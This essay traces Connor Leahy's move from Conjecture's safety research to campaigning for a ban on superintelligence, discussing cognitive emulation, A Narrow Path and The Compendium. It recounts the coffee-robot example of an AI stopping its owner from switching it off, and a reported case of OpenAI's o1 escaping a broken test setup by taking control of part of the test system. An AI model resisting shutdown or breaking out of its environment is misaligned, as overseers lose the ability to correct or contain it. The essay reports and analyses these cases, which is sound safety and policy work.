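# Connor Leahy's move from AI safety research at Conjecture to public campaigning, 2022 to 2026

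## Conjecture and its plan for safe AI, 2022 to 2023

Between 2022 and 2026, Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and company founder, moved from technical work on AI safety to political campaigning for limits on AI. He became known through EleutherAI, an online volunteer group he co-founded that built language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) and gave them away. In March 2022 he started Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. *Conjecture (org)*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates in public, lists the company's early lines of research as new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability, and the history and philosophy of alignment. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on developing superintelligence.

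Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people across nearly all of it. Leahy worries that companies will build AGI, and then superintelligence, before anyone knows how to align them. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he used the old example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If the robot is intelligent enough, its goal gives it a reason to keep its owner away from the off switch, even without malice or a will to live, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off.

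Checking a modern system for such tendencies is hard because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its output is good, and nobody can simply read from those numbers why the network gives a particular answer. Conjecture began with mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as "causally dissecting model behaviors".

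### The first eight months

In November 2022 the company published *Conjecture*, a retrospective on its first eight months. In it, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

A single unit in a network, a "neuron", often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one at a time explains little. To address this known obstacle, the interpretability team looked instead at polytopes, regions of the network's internal space within which it behaves like one simple linear function. They found less of this mixing in polytopes, but did not find a use for the discovery. Leahy and colleagues judged progress in interpretability by what concrete things it newly allowed researchers to do, and by that test they rated the practical value of polytopes "negligible".

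Other projects had similar results. A post called "Simulators", which treats a model like GPT as a simulator of many possible speakers rather than one agent with its own aims, was popular, but experienced researchers told the company that it did not help them. Refine, an incubator for independent researchers, ran a pilot with five participants but did not produce the radically different research agendas that Conjecture had wanted. The company also bound its staff to an "infohazard policy", rules for withholding findings that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and published the rules in the hope that others would copy them. As far as Conjecture knew, only one other organisation had adopted a similar policy, and it had done so privately.

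Conjecture then narrowed its research to a single agenda, replaced long projects with short cycles, and resolved to publish sooner and with less polish. It admitted that it had spent months making its research legible to funders. Charitable funding for alignment was too scarce for its plans, so it set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, and promised not to build models beyond the state of the art to support that business.

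Another change takes up only a few paragraphs of the retrospective but matters most for what Leahy did later. The founders had at first dismissed coordination among people who build and study AI as a lost cause. "Our opinion has shifted a lot since March," they wrote. They still had only modest steps in mind, namely workshops with other alignment labs, public debates, and patient conversations with engineers who had never heard a good technical case for alignment, and they did not mention laws or governments.

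The replies were friendlier than the self-assessment. Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, called the result his "88th percentile outcome", meaning he had thought it 87% likely that the company would turn out less competent on alignment than it did. He feared that selling products might be "the beginning of the end", because it could feed enthusiasm for AI and take up years of attention. He also found Conjecture's coordination work "a bit misguided and harmful" because it was too anxious to keep everyone comfortable and too reluctant to tell people that they might be helping to end civilisation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with Pace about the principle. He argued that bluntness can prevent cooperation with people whose work one thinks dangerous, and that somebody has to be able to talk to them. He agreed with the self-assessment that Conjecture's research had not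 yet cut at "the hard core of alignment". Alex Flint doubted the new tempo, since real progress in the field had tended to come from studying a problem for a long time.

Pace's complaint is strange to read now, because seven months later Leahy told Clearer Thinking that governments should shut down the race to AGI.

### The case against interpretability

By spring 2023, Leahy doubted that interpretability would make anyone safer, even if it succeeded. He made the argument in a talk at MIT in March and summarised it in August. Leahy (2023) concluded in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* that interpretability work would by default "likely be net dangerous".

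He gave two reasons. The technical one was that a general AI will not do all its thinking inside the network. It will learn as it goes, keep notes, call other programs and reason about its own reasoning, so even a perfect account of the network would leave out much of what determines its behaviour. AutoGPT, a program from that spring which Leahy described to Clearer Thinking, is an example. It runs a language model in a loop, lets it search the web, and stores conclusions in a separate long-term memory that feeds later steps. Someone who studied only the model's numbers would miss the part of the plan stored in a file. A reader of *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* objected that fetching outside data is slow, so an advanced system would improve itself rather than spread its thinking across outside tools. The reply flatly disagreed but conceded that this was a crux.

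The political reason is that labs will use what they learn about their models to make those models stronger, and have little incentive to accept monitoring in return. Leahy called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but very early, and said that for now it was more useful to AI companies as "a safety-washing tool" than as protection against catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued the opposite. He wrote that if developers could look inside models, they might systematically block every "jailbreak", a trick prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, whereas today they can only find such tricks by trial. The two positions are partly compatible, because Amodei describes what the knowledge could do and Leahy's second point concerns how companies would use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also lists capability gains among the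 field's risks, but says the field could help to prevent disaster. Leahy, who was still running a technical company, named no interpretability result in his written summary that had made a laboratory's models stronger, so his "net dangerous" rests on a judgement about institutions and their incentives.

### Cognitive emulation

A month before the talk, Conjecture had announced its alternative plan in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal by Leahy and Alfour dated 25 February. The goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A bounded system is one whose limits people can know before they use it. Leahy and Alfour called the approach CoEm for short.

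Conjecture wanted to use as little "Magic" as possible and to keep track of where it was used. Magic was its term for computation that works well for reasons nobody understands, and the usual way to make AI more capable is to add more of it. The builders would break a job into the kind of steps a person takes and implement each step in ordinary code or with a neural network, whichever suited it. Each step had to do what the corresponding piece of human reasoning does without "leaking", Conjecture's word for having unaccounted-for side effects. The plan did not involve copying neurons or scanning brains. Conjecture compared its approach to the programming language Rust, which protects programmers from a class of memory errors by default and makes them write the word "unsafe" around any code that gives up the protection.

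The proposal's example is a single line: systems should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The proposal does not develop it, but its principles suggest something like the following. The program picks a few candidate moves, as a club player would. For each, it works through the likely replies, two or three moves deep, and checks the resulting positions for things a coach could name, such as an undefended piece or an exposed king. It then compares the results and chooses a move. Plain code can list the legal moves and look ahead. Judging whether a king is exposed may need a small neural network, and the builders would mark that part as Magic and restrict its inputs and outputs. Each step records its result. If the program gives away a knight, a person can open the record, find that it predicted winning the queen two moves later, and check whether that was right.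 Because the program looks at most three moves ahead and weighs only the listed considerations, its builders can say roughly how well it will play before it plays a game.

Leahy stressed to Clearer Thinking that the record of a system's reasoning has to be the real cause of its output. GPT-4 will explain code it wrote, he said, but if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, it may give a different one, because the model has no access to its own workings. A finished CoEm system would supply a "causal reasoning trace", and the user could "double-click" on any step to see the evidence for it. To argue that this is possible, he used the laptop in front of him as an example. No single person understands all of it, he said, but for every part there is an engineer, a blueprint or a textbook that explains why it works, since otherwise thousands of people could not have built it together.

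Spencer Greenberg, the host, objected that scientists often leap by intuition and find the reasons afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He answered that neural networks could supply the intuition within single steps, while the information passed between steps stayed as limited as human language, and that most science happens on paper and between people anyway. That is plausible for engineering but less so for chess, the proposal's own example. A commenter beneath Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, who gave his chess rating as about 1400, pointed out that most of his ability to see good moves comes from an "entirely opaque intuition". If that is how people play, a faithful emulation would put most of the skill inside a step that nobody can inspect.

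### Why "bounded" is less than "aligned"

Leahy acknowledged that the plan did not solve alignment. "I do not know how to build an aligned system," he told Clearer Thinking. He said that an aligned system asked to shoot its user in the foot would refuse and bring flowers, whereas a CoEm system "takes off the whole leg". The bounds limit how much the system can do, but not what someone can ask it to do. Conjecture wrote in a footnote that a malicious or careless user could still wreck everything.

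The bounds are also easy to break. Leahy said the guarantee would no longer hold if someone put the system in a loop like AutoGPT's and told it to build nanotechnology. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023) is a critique that quotes at length from his interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). According to the critique, he expected that someone could make such a system superhuman simply by "changing variables", with fatal results. The system would therefore need a responsible user, a strict protocol, and state-level protection from theft.

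Leahy and Alfour considered this acceptable because CoEm was a stopgap. Its bounded systems would do useful work at a human level, above all alignment research, and get the world through the dangerous years. In the same interview, Leahy imagined using them to produce enormous wealth and offering other people whatever they wanted, "in return, don't build AGI". He also spoke of merging the effort with one or more national governments. The technical plan therefore already depended on a political one in April 2023.

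### The objections, and what became of them

Readers first asked whether anyone would use CoEm. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (2023), by the forum users Orpheus16 and NicholasKees and a colleague, asked whether CoEm could compete with systems full of Magic or would work only if governments banned them. Conjecture had already conceded that CoEm was "a slower path to get to AGI" and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a great deal of bespoke human work and was far weaker than the self-taught AlphaZero. In the comments on Conjecture's post, one reader said they would have liked the project much better seven years earlier. Another estimated that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and guessed that Conjecture had a few million, but he was thinking of systems modelled on brain circuits, which the proposal had ruled out. Whatever the cost, a slower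 method would lose the race to AGI unless someone slowed the race down, and by June Leahy was arguing that someone should.

A harder question was whether the bounds would hold once the parts were working together. One commenter noted that building a system from components does not in itself make it interpretable or controllable, so the builders would have to show this for each design. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* raised the problem of growth, noting that full knowledge of a two-year-old's brain would reveal what the child can do today but not what it will be able to do at thirty. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* (2023) argued that a system that writes in seconds what takes a person hours is hardly within human limits. A commenter under Conjecture's post added that a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed amount to a different kind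 of system.

When Greenberg asked what "no smarter than a human" could mean, Leahy withdrew the phrase and substituted "solves problems the way humans solve them". He added that he expected the systems to be superhuman in some respects, if only because they do not sleep. This change considerably weakens the proposal. Part of its appeal was that laws and institutions already cope with beings of human ability, but that depends on human speed and numbers as much as on human ways of thinking. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the forum, doubted that existing institutions could cope even with humans, since the companies racing to build AGI are made up of humans and institutions were not restraining them.

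Conjecture did not claim that its ideas were new. It credited similar ones to Olah, the research organisation Ought and several others, and described its own contribution as taking them seriously and putting them together. Commenters also named Eric Drexler's "open agency" model and the older tradition of cognitive architectures, which build a mind out of separate modules. Several complained that the post described what a safe system should be like but not how to make one, and one said it read like "a wish" and "not like a research agenda".

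That complaint was fair to the text. Conjecture deliberately withheld most technical details because, it said, other companies were racing. The policy may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with nothing to test. The work Conjecture had made public by then, such as the polytope result, came from the interpretability research it was leaving. It had not built a CoEm system with a checkable trace and a bound that still holds when parts are combined, and in June 2023 Leahy still called a complete one "hypothetical". Conjecture's website later promoted the idea as "Legible AI workflows" that users can read and correct, which covers the trace but leaves the bound unproven. A reply to *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* had promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a reader further down the thread asked whether it was still coming.

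## Campaigning beside the research, and "A Narrow Path", 2023 to October 2024

Leahy began campaigning within weeks of announcing cognitive emulation, while still running Conjecture. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy signed it. By June, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous assessment of Conjecture, he was doing "a lot of outreach to policymakers in the UK", as well as podcasts and press interviews.

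That year he spoke at the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, and asked for three measures: liability for developers whose systems cause harm, a legal cap on the computation that goes into a model, and a tested way to halt deployments, so that nobody has to work out how to shut down a dangerous system during an emergency. None of these measures depends on solving alignment. The cap would also have helped Conjecture's own, slower method compete.

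ControlAI started in the same year under Andrea Miotti. Some accounts describe Leahy as a co-founder and others as an adviser. London Futurists' *A narrow path to a good future with AI*, the notes to a podcast episode, names only Miotti as founder.

By October, *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, had proposed a specific cap. It recommended a worldwide ban on developing models with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Miotti and Wasil estimated that this was around the size of ChatGPT. A multinational consortium would enforce the cap and study how to control powerful systems. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to show evidence of safety first. Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals,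 lists one by a writer named Bilge that would ban development only above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the cap in *Taking control*.

In November 2023 Leahy took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park.

### The outside critique of June 2023

The anonymous critique appeared on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism (EA) movement, which looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers and has funded much AI safety work. The writers described themselves as a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the EA community.

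The critics rated most of Conjecture's public research below the average machine-learning conference paper. They thought the posts on simulators and polytopes made confident claims based on little evidence, which looked cherry-picked. They preferred the work of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory with similar funding. They could hardly judge cognitive emulation because Conjecture was withholding the details, and they suggested showing it to a few trusted outsiders. Conjecture had raised about $10 million and grown to at least 22 people, which the critics considered too many for a group without a promising line of research.

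Researchers had also left Conjecture. The two people who wrote "Simulators" under the joint name janus went in late 2022. Many interpretability researchers followed after the company turned to cognitive emulation, among them Lee Sharkey, the lead author on Conjecture's post about sparse autoencoders. These networks separate a model's tangled internal activity into distinct features, and they later became a standard interpretability tool. The post was probably Conjecture's most useful research.

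The harshest criticism concerned Leahy's character and trustworthiness. The writers said that he had overstated his 2019 replication of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, though they noted that he had published the errors himself. They said that he had changed his position on releasing models more than once, and that Conjecture had emphasised products more when describing itself to investors than to safety funders. They also reported that Conjecture overstated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to governments, and that its outreach was reducing goodwill among policymakers. For the claims about investors and governments, they relied on confidential sources and described no incident that a reader could check. They advised people not to work at Conjecture, but welcomed the public attention that Leahy had brought to AI risk.

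Conjecture's leaders called the document a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They accused the writers of drawing on confidential discussions with funders from August 2022. The writers replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own views. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, and spent most of its reply on strategy. Its leaders wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence by choice, not because the market forced them to, and that anyone who cared about the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence". A ban later became ControlAI's central demand. Conjecture's leaders had publicly called for one almost three years before Leahy announced that he was joining ControlAI.

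Commenters disagreed. Marius thought it unfair to judge a laboratory on early output when it was making many quick bets in the hope of one large success. He knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on sparse coding, and former staff had told him that Leahy was open with investors about his motives. Rohin asked how funders were supposed to choose among groups if not by results. He also persuaded Marius that advising people against working somewhere needs no more evidence than advising them to work there. A former EleutherAI colleague who called Leahy a friend shared the disappointment with the research but found the attack on Leahy's character unconvincing.

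A commenter named Erik, who worked at CHAI, an academic safety centre, gave a good answer to the criticism of Leahy's outreach. He argued that someone advising a government needs to have thought hard about the problem and to know the range of opinion in the field, and that Leahy did fairly well on both. Erik could name people he considered more expert, but "closer to 10 than 100". The complaint about research quality is much better supported than the one about outreach to policymakers, because Conjecture had itself criticised the quality of its research.

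### The quarrel over saying it in public

In autumn 2023, Leahy and Alfour criticized the AI safety community in an essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that "in a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped," and put the chance that everyone dies if it continues at more than 10%. They claimed that many safety researchers agreed but did not say so publicly and gave more prominence to milder views, which led politicians and the public to see a halt as a fringe idea. Leahy and Alfour called this one of the biggest direct obstacles they had met in their efforts to inform and coordinate people.

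Leahy and Alfour's newest example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach certain levels of danger. Safety researchers were praising these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private wish for a halt. Leahy and Alfour thought laboratory heads hid their views to stay in the race, while safety researchers did so to keep their ties with the laboratories and seem reasonable to politicians. In their view, both groups hoped to gain influence this way while the time left before AGI kept shrinking.

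A commenter who was friendly with many of the people under attack called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial". His best point was that the essay attributes a belief to people who may not hold it. He wrote that if he were running the United States, he would slow AI development considerably, but without strong international coordination he would mostly want safety standards similar to the scaling policies. Someone with that view can agree that a saner world would have stopped and still sincerely support scaling policies in this one. The essay does not rule out this possibility before using the first belief to accuse people of lying. Another commenter, who had less faith in such policies even if a regulator imposed them, thought the real disagreement with Leahy and Alfour was over how well the policies would work.

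*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the essay's two authors, answered other critics, who had complained that leaving something out is not lying. It defined a lie as anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, including omissions and accidents. Even an honest person can lie steadily by repeating a group's stock answers. When newcomers raise sound objections, the group finds it easier to prepare replies than to change, and the newcomers come away sincerely convinced. The follow-up advised against arguing with such people in private, because it lets them rehearse their answers.

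The definition makes the charge easier to prove but much weaker. If an honest person can lie by accident, then showing that someone lied does not show cowardice, which is what the title alleged. The follow-up does have one direct piece of evidence, a critic who told its author that he planned to keep his most relevant opinions private. Its advice reverses Conjecture's approach in 2022, when the founders favoured patient conversations with engineers.

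The argument for speaking out continued after the quarrel. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged people who had joined AI companies for safety reasons, and privately preferred a ban on AGI, to say so openly.

### What "A Narrow Path" proposes

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a complete plan for avoiding extinction by AI. It claimed the work as its own in a later campaign document, *The Direct Institutional Plan*. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, named Miotti as the lead author. Neither source credits Leahy with any of the writing.

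The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undermine those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists work out how to measure and predict machine intelligence and use that knowledge to build powerful AI that people can control.

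Miotti explained the choices to the host Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expected superintelligence in three to 15 years if nobody intervened. He called the 20 years "a forcing function" because a definite number lets the planners check whether each set of measures would hold that long. Governments also need time to set up institutions and develop a new science. He stressed that other AI development would continue, and expected machines to take over most labour even without superintelligence.

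Phase 0 forbids three kinds of system outright. The first is AI that improves other AI, because a system that can raise its own ability can escape any limit on that ability. To spare ordinary software, "A Narrow Path" limits this rule to "found systems", meaning programs, such as language models, that come from a mathematical search instead of being written by people. Under the rule, developers could not use GPT-4 for considerable help in building GPT-5, but they could still use AI to transcribe a meeting, and a chip company could use it to design chips.

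The second is AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti had an example from September 2024, when a fault in the setup of a security test left OpenAI's o1 model with a task that did not work. The model gained control of part of the surrounding test system, started a new copy of the task and solved it there. It stayed on the server but crossed a boundary meant to contain it.

The third is "unbounded" AI, a system whose abilities its developer cannot state in advance. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will carry before building it, and the developer of a network that only reads cancer scans can be similarly confident that it will not hack a computer. ControlAI's *Country Agnostic DIP Brief*, a separate policy paper, words this as a ban on systems without a "safety case", a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities.

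This third rule would write Conjecture's idea of a bounded system into law. It also covers more than Miotti's assurance about other AI suggests. He told the Future of Life Institute that bounding a fully general system is possible in principle but "just hasn't been done". Until someone does it, a strict regulator could refuse nearly every general-purpose language model, however far from superintelligence.

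A fourth condition limits how generally intelligent any system may become. Since nobody can measure that directly, the plan uses computation as a proxy and requires developers to get a licence for models above certain compute thresholds. It also includes a test for systems that become very capable with little computation. If an AI outperforms human remote workers at their own tasks, the regulator treats it as having crossed a threshold. The limit on general intelligence is hard to reconcile with Miotti's forecast that machines will soon do most labour, unless many narrow systems each do one job.

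A further rule caps the computing power of each data centre, whatever it is running, so that training a forbidden model would take long enough to give inspectors a chance to notice. To take invented figures, if the model needs 10^27 operations and the cap holds a centre to 10^19 useful operations a second, training takes 10^8 seconds, or about three years and two months. If the owners smuggle in enough chips to double the speed, it still takes 19 months. Miotti compared this to the "breakout time" of a country that decides to build a nuclear bomb.

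Two new international bodies would support the national laws. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that countries enforce the rules. GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would work under tight security on research too advanced for private companies and share the proven results with member states.

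### One training run under the rules

Suppose a British company wants to train a general model that writes software, and the training run would use enough computation to need a licence. The company applies to the national regulator before it starts, and the run has to fit inside a data centre that is itself under the cap.

The company had planned to let its current model write and test much of the new training code. The regulator forbids this because one found system would be substantially improving another, so human engineers have to do the work. The company must also show that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Miotti suggested keeping all chemistry out of the training data and showing that the model has not learned it elsewhere. Another way would be to use an interpretability method good enough to show what the model can do, which Conjecture had failed to produce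 in 2022.

After training, outside inspectors test whether the model can escape its test environment. If it can, the company must remove or contain that ability, or else get rid of the model. Finally, the inspectors compare the model with people doing the same jobs remotely. If the model outperforms them in every job, the company faces the restrictions for a much larger model, even if it stayed within its compute limit.

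### Objections to the plan

Some readers of the announcement objected to the rule against AI improving AI. One thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems left most software alone. Another reader pointed out that the definition seemed to cover nearly every useful modern AI, including ChatGPT. Miotti conceded that the boundary is a matter of degree and left the hard cases to courts. Those cases included everyday practice at the AI companies the rule was meant for, which were already using their models to speed up their own engineers.

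Training that needs less computation is a more serious problem. A reader who had just written a rival plan, *A Path to Human Autonomy*, argued that watching large data centres does little to stop better algorithms, which let a small centre do what once took a large one. Docker raised a related point, that models such as o1 gain ability by computing longer when they answer, which a limit on training does not catch. Miotti said this "challenges" the regime but "doesn't invalidate it", since the bans and the remote-worker test do not depend on computation. Those measures catch some of these systems, but only if somebody brings the system to a regulator, which a group training a model in secret on ordinary hardware would not do.

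Docker also asked about developers who hide a large run by spreading it over a hundred data centres. Miotti answered that slow connections make this inefficient and that sanctions would deter it. With the invented figures above, ten linked centres would cut three years to about four months if the links caused no delay, so the cap depends heavily on slow links. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a treaty regime under which states would also restrict research on distributed training and on general AI capabilities, and would monitor even small clusters if they could run catastrophically dangerous models. The research restrictions would respond to the algorithm objection, but they would require states to police what scientists study.

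Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that governments should at least try cooperating with China first, because the alternative was war between nuclear powers. Enforcement would be easier because data centres are large and use a lot of power, few companies can make the chips, and future chips could report whether a training run has a licence. His precedents were the IAEA, the ban on biological weapons and the near-universal refusal to clone humans. The biological weapons ban is a poor precedent for a regime that must catch cheats, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Miotti admitted that states sometimes defect from such agreements, and by his own account a single defection could be fatal with superintelligence.

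Miotti also had to explain why a poorer country would join. Docker used Nigeria as an example and doubted that GUARD would share its discoveries, since most would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Miotti agreed about the danger, and he said that some discoveries might be shared only with member governments.

One reader checked the sources in the plan's introduction and found that about half the factual claims held up. The plan cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test to support its statement that people can create AI to rival humanity. Another reader noted that the plan claimed companies were saying publicly that superintelligence was a matter of "when", but the two sources it cited used the phrases "could arrive" and "I expect". One of those sources was a personal essay. The first reader thought that one of the two claims marked down for poor sourcing was likely true and the other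 could be, and considered the document typical of advocacy.

The last objection was that the proposed system might concentrate power. Miotti told Docker that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and few people consider this tyranny. He added that if dangerous AI spreads first, governments will need far more surveillance to contain it later. The argument is good for private citizens, but it does not cover the states and officials who would run the system.

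Audience members pressed that point at a London Futurists webinar on 9 November 2024, where Miotti was a panellist. The panel ran out of time for written questions, so Wood (2024) posted them afterwards in *The Narrow Path*, with answers from himself and others but not from Miotti. One person feared that one or two states might entrench themselves in power before the international phase began. Another noted that major member states would hold permanent vetoes on the plan's executive board, as they do on the UN Security Council, and recalled that a veto had blocked international control of atomic energy in 1946.

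Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, answered that states would agree to a treaty with vetoes much sooner than to one without. He proposed a quick treaty for the safety phase and a stronger one later. The leading AI states would keep their vetoes while the rules were new, and would later have to agree to give them up.

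## "The Compendium" and its readers' objections, late 2024

"A Narrow Path" lists laws and institutions. Later in the autumn of 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti explained in *The Compendium* why they wanted such drastic measures. They wrote for people with no prior knowledge of AI. They admitted that most of their points had appeared before, but thought nobody had yet put the whole worldview in one place. They called *The Compendium* a living document and asked readers who disagreed to say where the argument stopped convincing them.

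Leahy described the origins of The Compendium in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), an interview dated 22 November. He said the idea was his, but that it was "very much a team project" and he had probably not contributed the most. The existing arguments, he said, were scattered across blog posts and interviews and full of jargon that newcomers don't need. He also wanted to criticise organisations that others in the field had reasons not to criticise, and thought he could because "my money doesn't really depend on anyone". This overstated his independence, since he ran a for-profit company with outside investors.

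### From grown systems to superintelligence

The argument starts from the fact that nobody fully understands neural networks, which developers grow from data. Leahy contrasted them with ordinary software, which gets harder to extend as it gets bigger. He retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database program, some 20 million lines of code in which any small change breaks thousands of tests. Complexity eventually stops such a program from growing, but developers can strengthen a language model by adding data and chips, without understanding it any better.

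This is the best-supported step. Researchers described the same ignorance in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared the work to gardening, in which someone can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

The Compendium then argues that no science of intelligence can predict what a model will be able to do. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that a real science would prove how intelligent a system must be to drive a car. The nearest thing he knew of was the mathematical limit on sorting. A program that sorts by comparing two items at a time gets one of two answers from each comparison, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k starting orders. Eight items can start in 40,320 orders, but 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768, so no such program can always sort eight items with fewer than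 16 comparisons.

Nobody has a comparable result for driving or for running a company. AI companies have "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's average error in guessing the next word falls as they add computation and data. But the formulas do not predict which abilities a model will have at a given error. Leahy compared this work to that of Victorian naturalists, who found real patterns among animals without the genetics that explains them.

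Without a theory, Leahy and his colleagues rely on the trend of AI systems passing human benchmarks. Leahy thinks intelligence consists of many smaller tasks with no magic ingredient. His own job as a chief executive consists of tasks such as talking, writing and judging products, and he said ChatGPT could already do many of them. Once a system can do everything a person can do at a computer, it can also do AI research. Its owners can copy it a million times, and the copies can share what they learn and don't tire. Leahy expected superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than all of humanity, within about six months of that point.

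Unlike the benchmarks, which are evidence, the six-month figure is a judgement, and it is hard to justify without a theory of how a model's error relates to its abilities. If nobody knows how small a model's error must be before it can drive, nobody can say how long self-improvement will take. That uncertainty is also a good reason for caution, because nobody can promise that the change will be slow.

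Docker, who also hosted this interview, raised the example of self-driving cars, which had once seemed so close that he decided against getting a driving licence. Leahy answered that people misjudge exponential growth. If progress took a century to reach 3 units out of 100 but now doubles every two years, the remainder takes only about ten years. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that progress keeps doubling. Docker also said that economists saw no automation in the official figures. Leahy replied that gross domestic product misses much, including nearly all the value of Wikipedia. That explains how the figures could miss automation, but it isn't evidence that automation was happening.

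Many readers thought the weakest step in the argument was the one from superintelligence to extinction. Leahy and his co-authors argue that people drove many animals to extinction without hating them, and that a far more capable AI would reshape the world with the same indifference. In a March 2025 episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, also titled *The Compendium*, Leahy and Alfour presented this idea as "intelligence domination".

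One reader found no detailed argument for extinction beyond this comparison and thought a sceptic could finish the document unconvinced. Another said the comparison could also support the opposite conclusion, since people have created nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. A critic pointed out that armies could overthrow most civilian governments but seldom do. Others replied that a coup requires many people to coordinate, which would be much easier for copies of a single AI.

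The reply on behalf of the five was that they were improving this part, and that very technical readers made the complaint far more often than non-technical ones. This is not very reassuring, because newcomers are the least able to notice a missing step. When someone suggested admitting early how strange the claim sounds, the reply was that such hedging makes writers seem more uncertain and defensive than they are.

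### Why technical work would not be enough

The main reason for turning to politics, given in the chapter on AI safety, is that researchers will not solve the control problem in time. The chapter sets a very high standard for a solution. People would have to work out what they want, settle disagreements among cultures, religions and states, and foresee the consequences of acting on those values, which requires better science in every technical field. Even a complete account of one language model would not be enough, just as neuroscience cannot explain how a company works. Leahy and his co-authors thought this would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and "billions or trillions of dollars".

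A reader doubted that alignment requires so much work, arguing that developers could align an AI to a constitution with procedures for resolving disputes and amending itself, without settling every conflict of values in advance. Later work tends to support the reader. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, models learn much about human values from their training text, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models builds on this. A model can understand human values without acting on them, so the problem remains, but some of the enormous amount of work *The Compendium* describes may be unnecessary.

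Leahy and his co-authors dismissed much current safety work as "whack-a-mole", in which developers notice bad behaviour and train the model not to show it, without fixing the cause. A reader objected that good behaviour does generalise to new situations. A researcher who had co-written a recent paper replied that three studies had found it transfers poorly from chatbots to agents, models that act through software tools. A model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may still do it when given the tools. Another commenter noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused in 85% of cases. The exchange suggests that such training is unreliable, which is a weaker claim than saying it only hides the problem.

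*The Compendium* repeated Leahy's 2023 warning that companies would use interpretability to race faster, and a reader again asked how. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* supports a different doubt, that nobody may be able to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to understand. Amodei is more hopeful. He wrote that people had long thought it impossible to see inside these models, but that recent papers had shown interpretability can help.

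Some researchers hope to have AI do the alignment research. "The Compendium" answers that people would still have to check the results, like "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins". It argues that checking would take years, and that there would be much less time than that once AGI existed. One reader expected a smaller gap, with smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones, who would have to show all their working and pass tests in extreme situations. This disagreement depends on how fast AI improves.

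Two later essays lean towards the pessimists on this point. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the hope that an "AI scientist" will solve alignment for everyone, though it welcomes a growing role for AI in safety research. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and probably less hard than the Apollo programme. It still does not expect the field to finish in time, and is uncomfortable with leaving AGI to align itself unsupervised. A reader can therefore think the Compendium greatly exaggerates the difficulty of alignment and still expect the solution to come too late.

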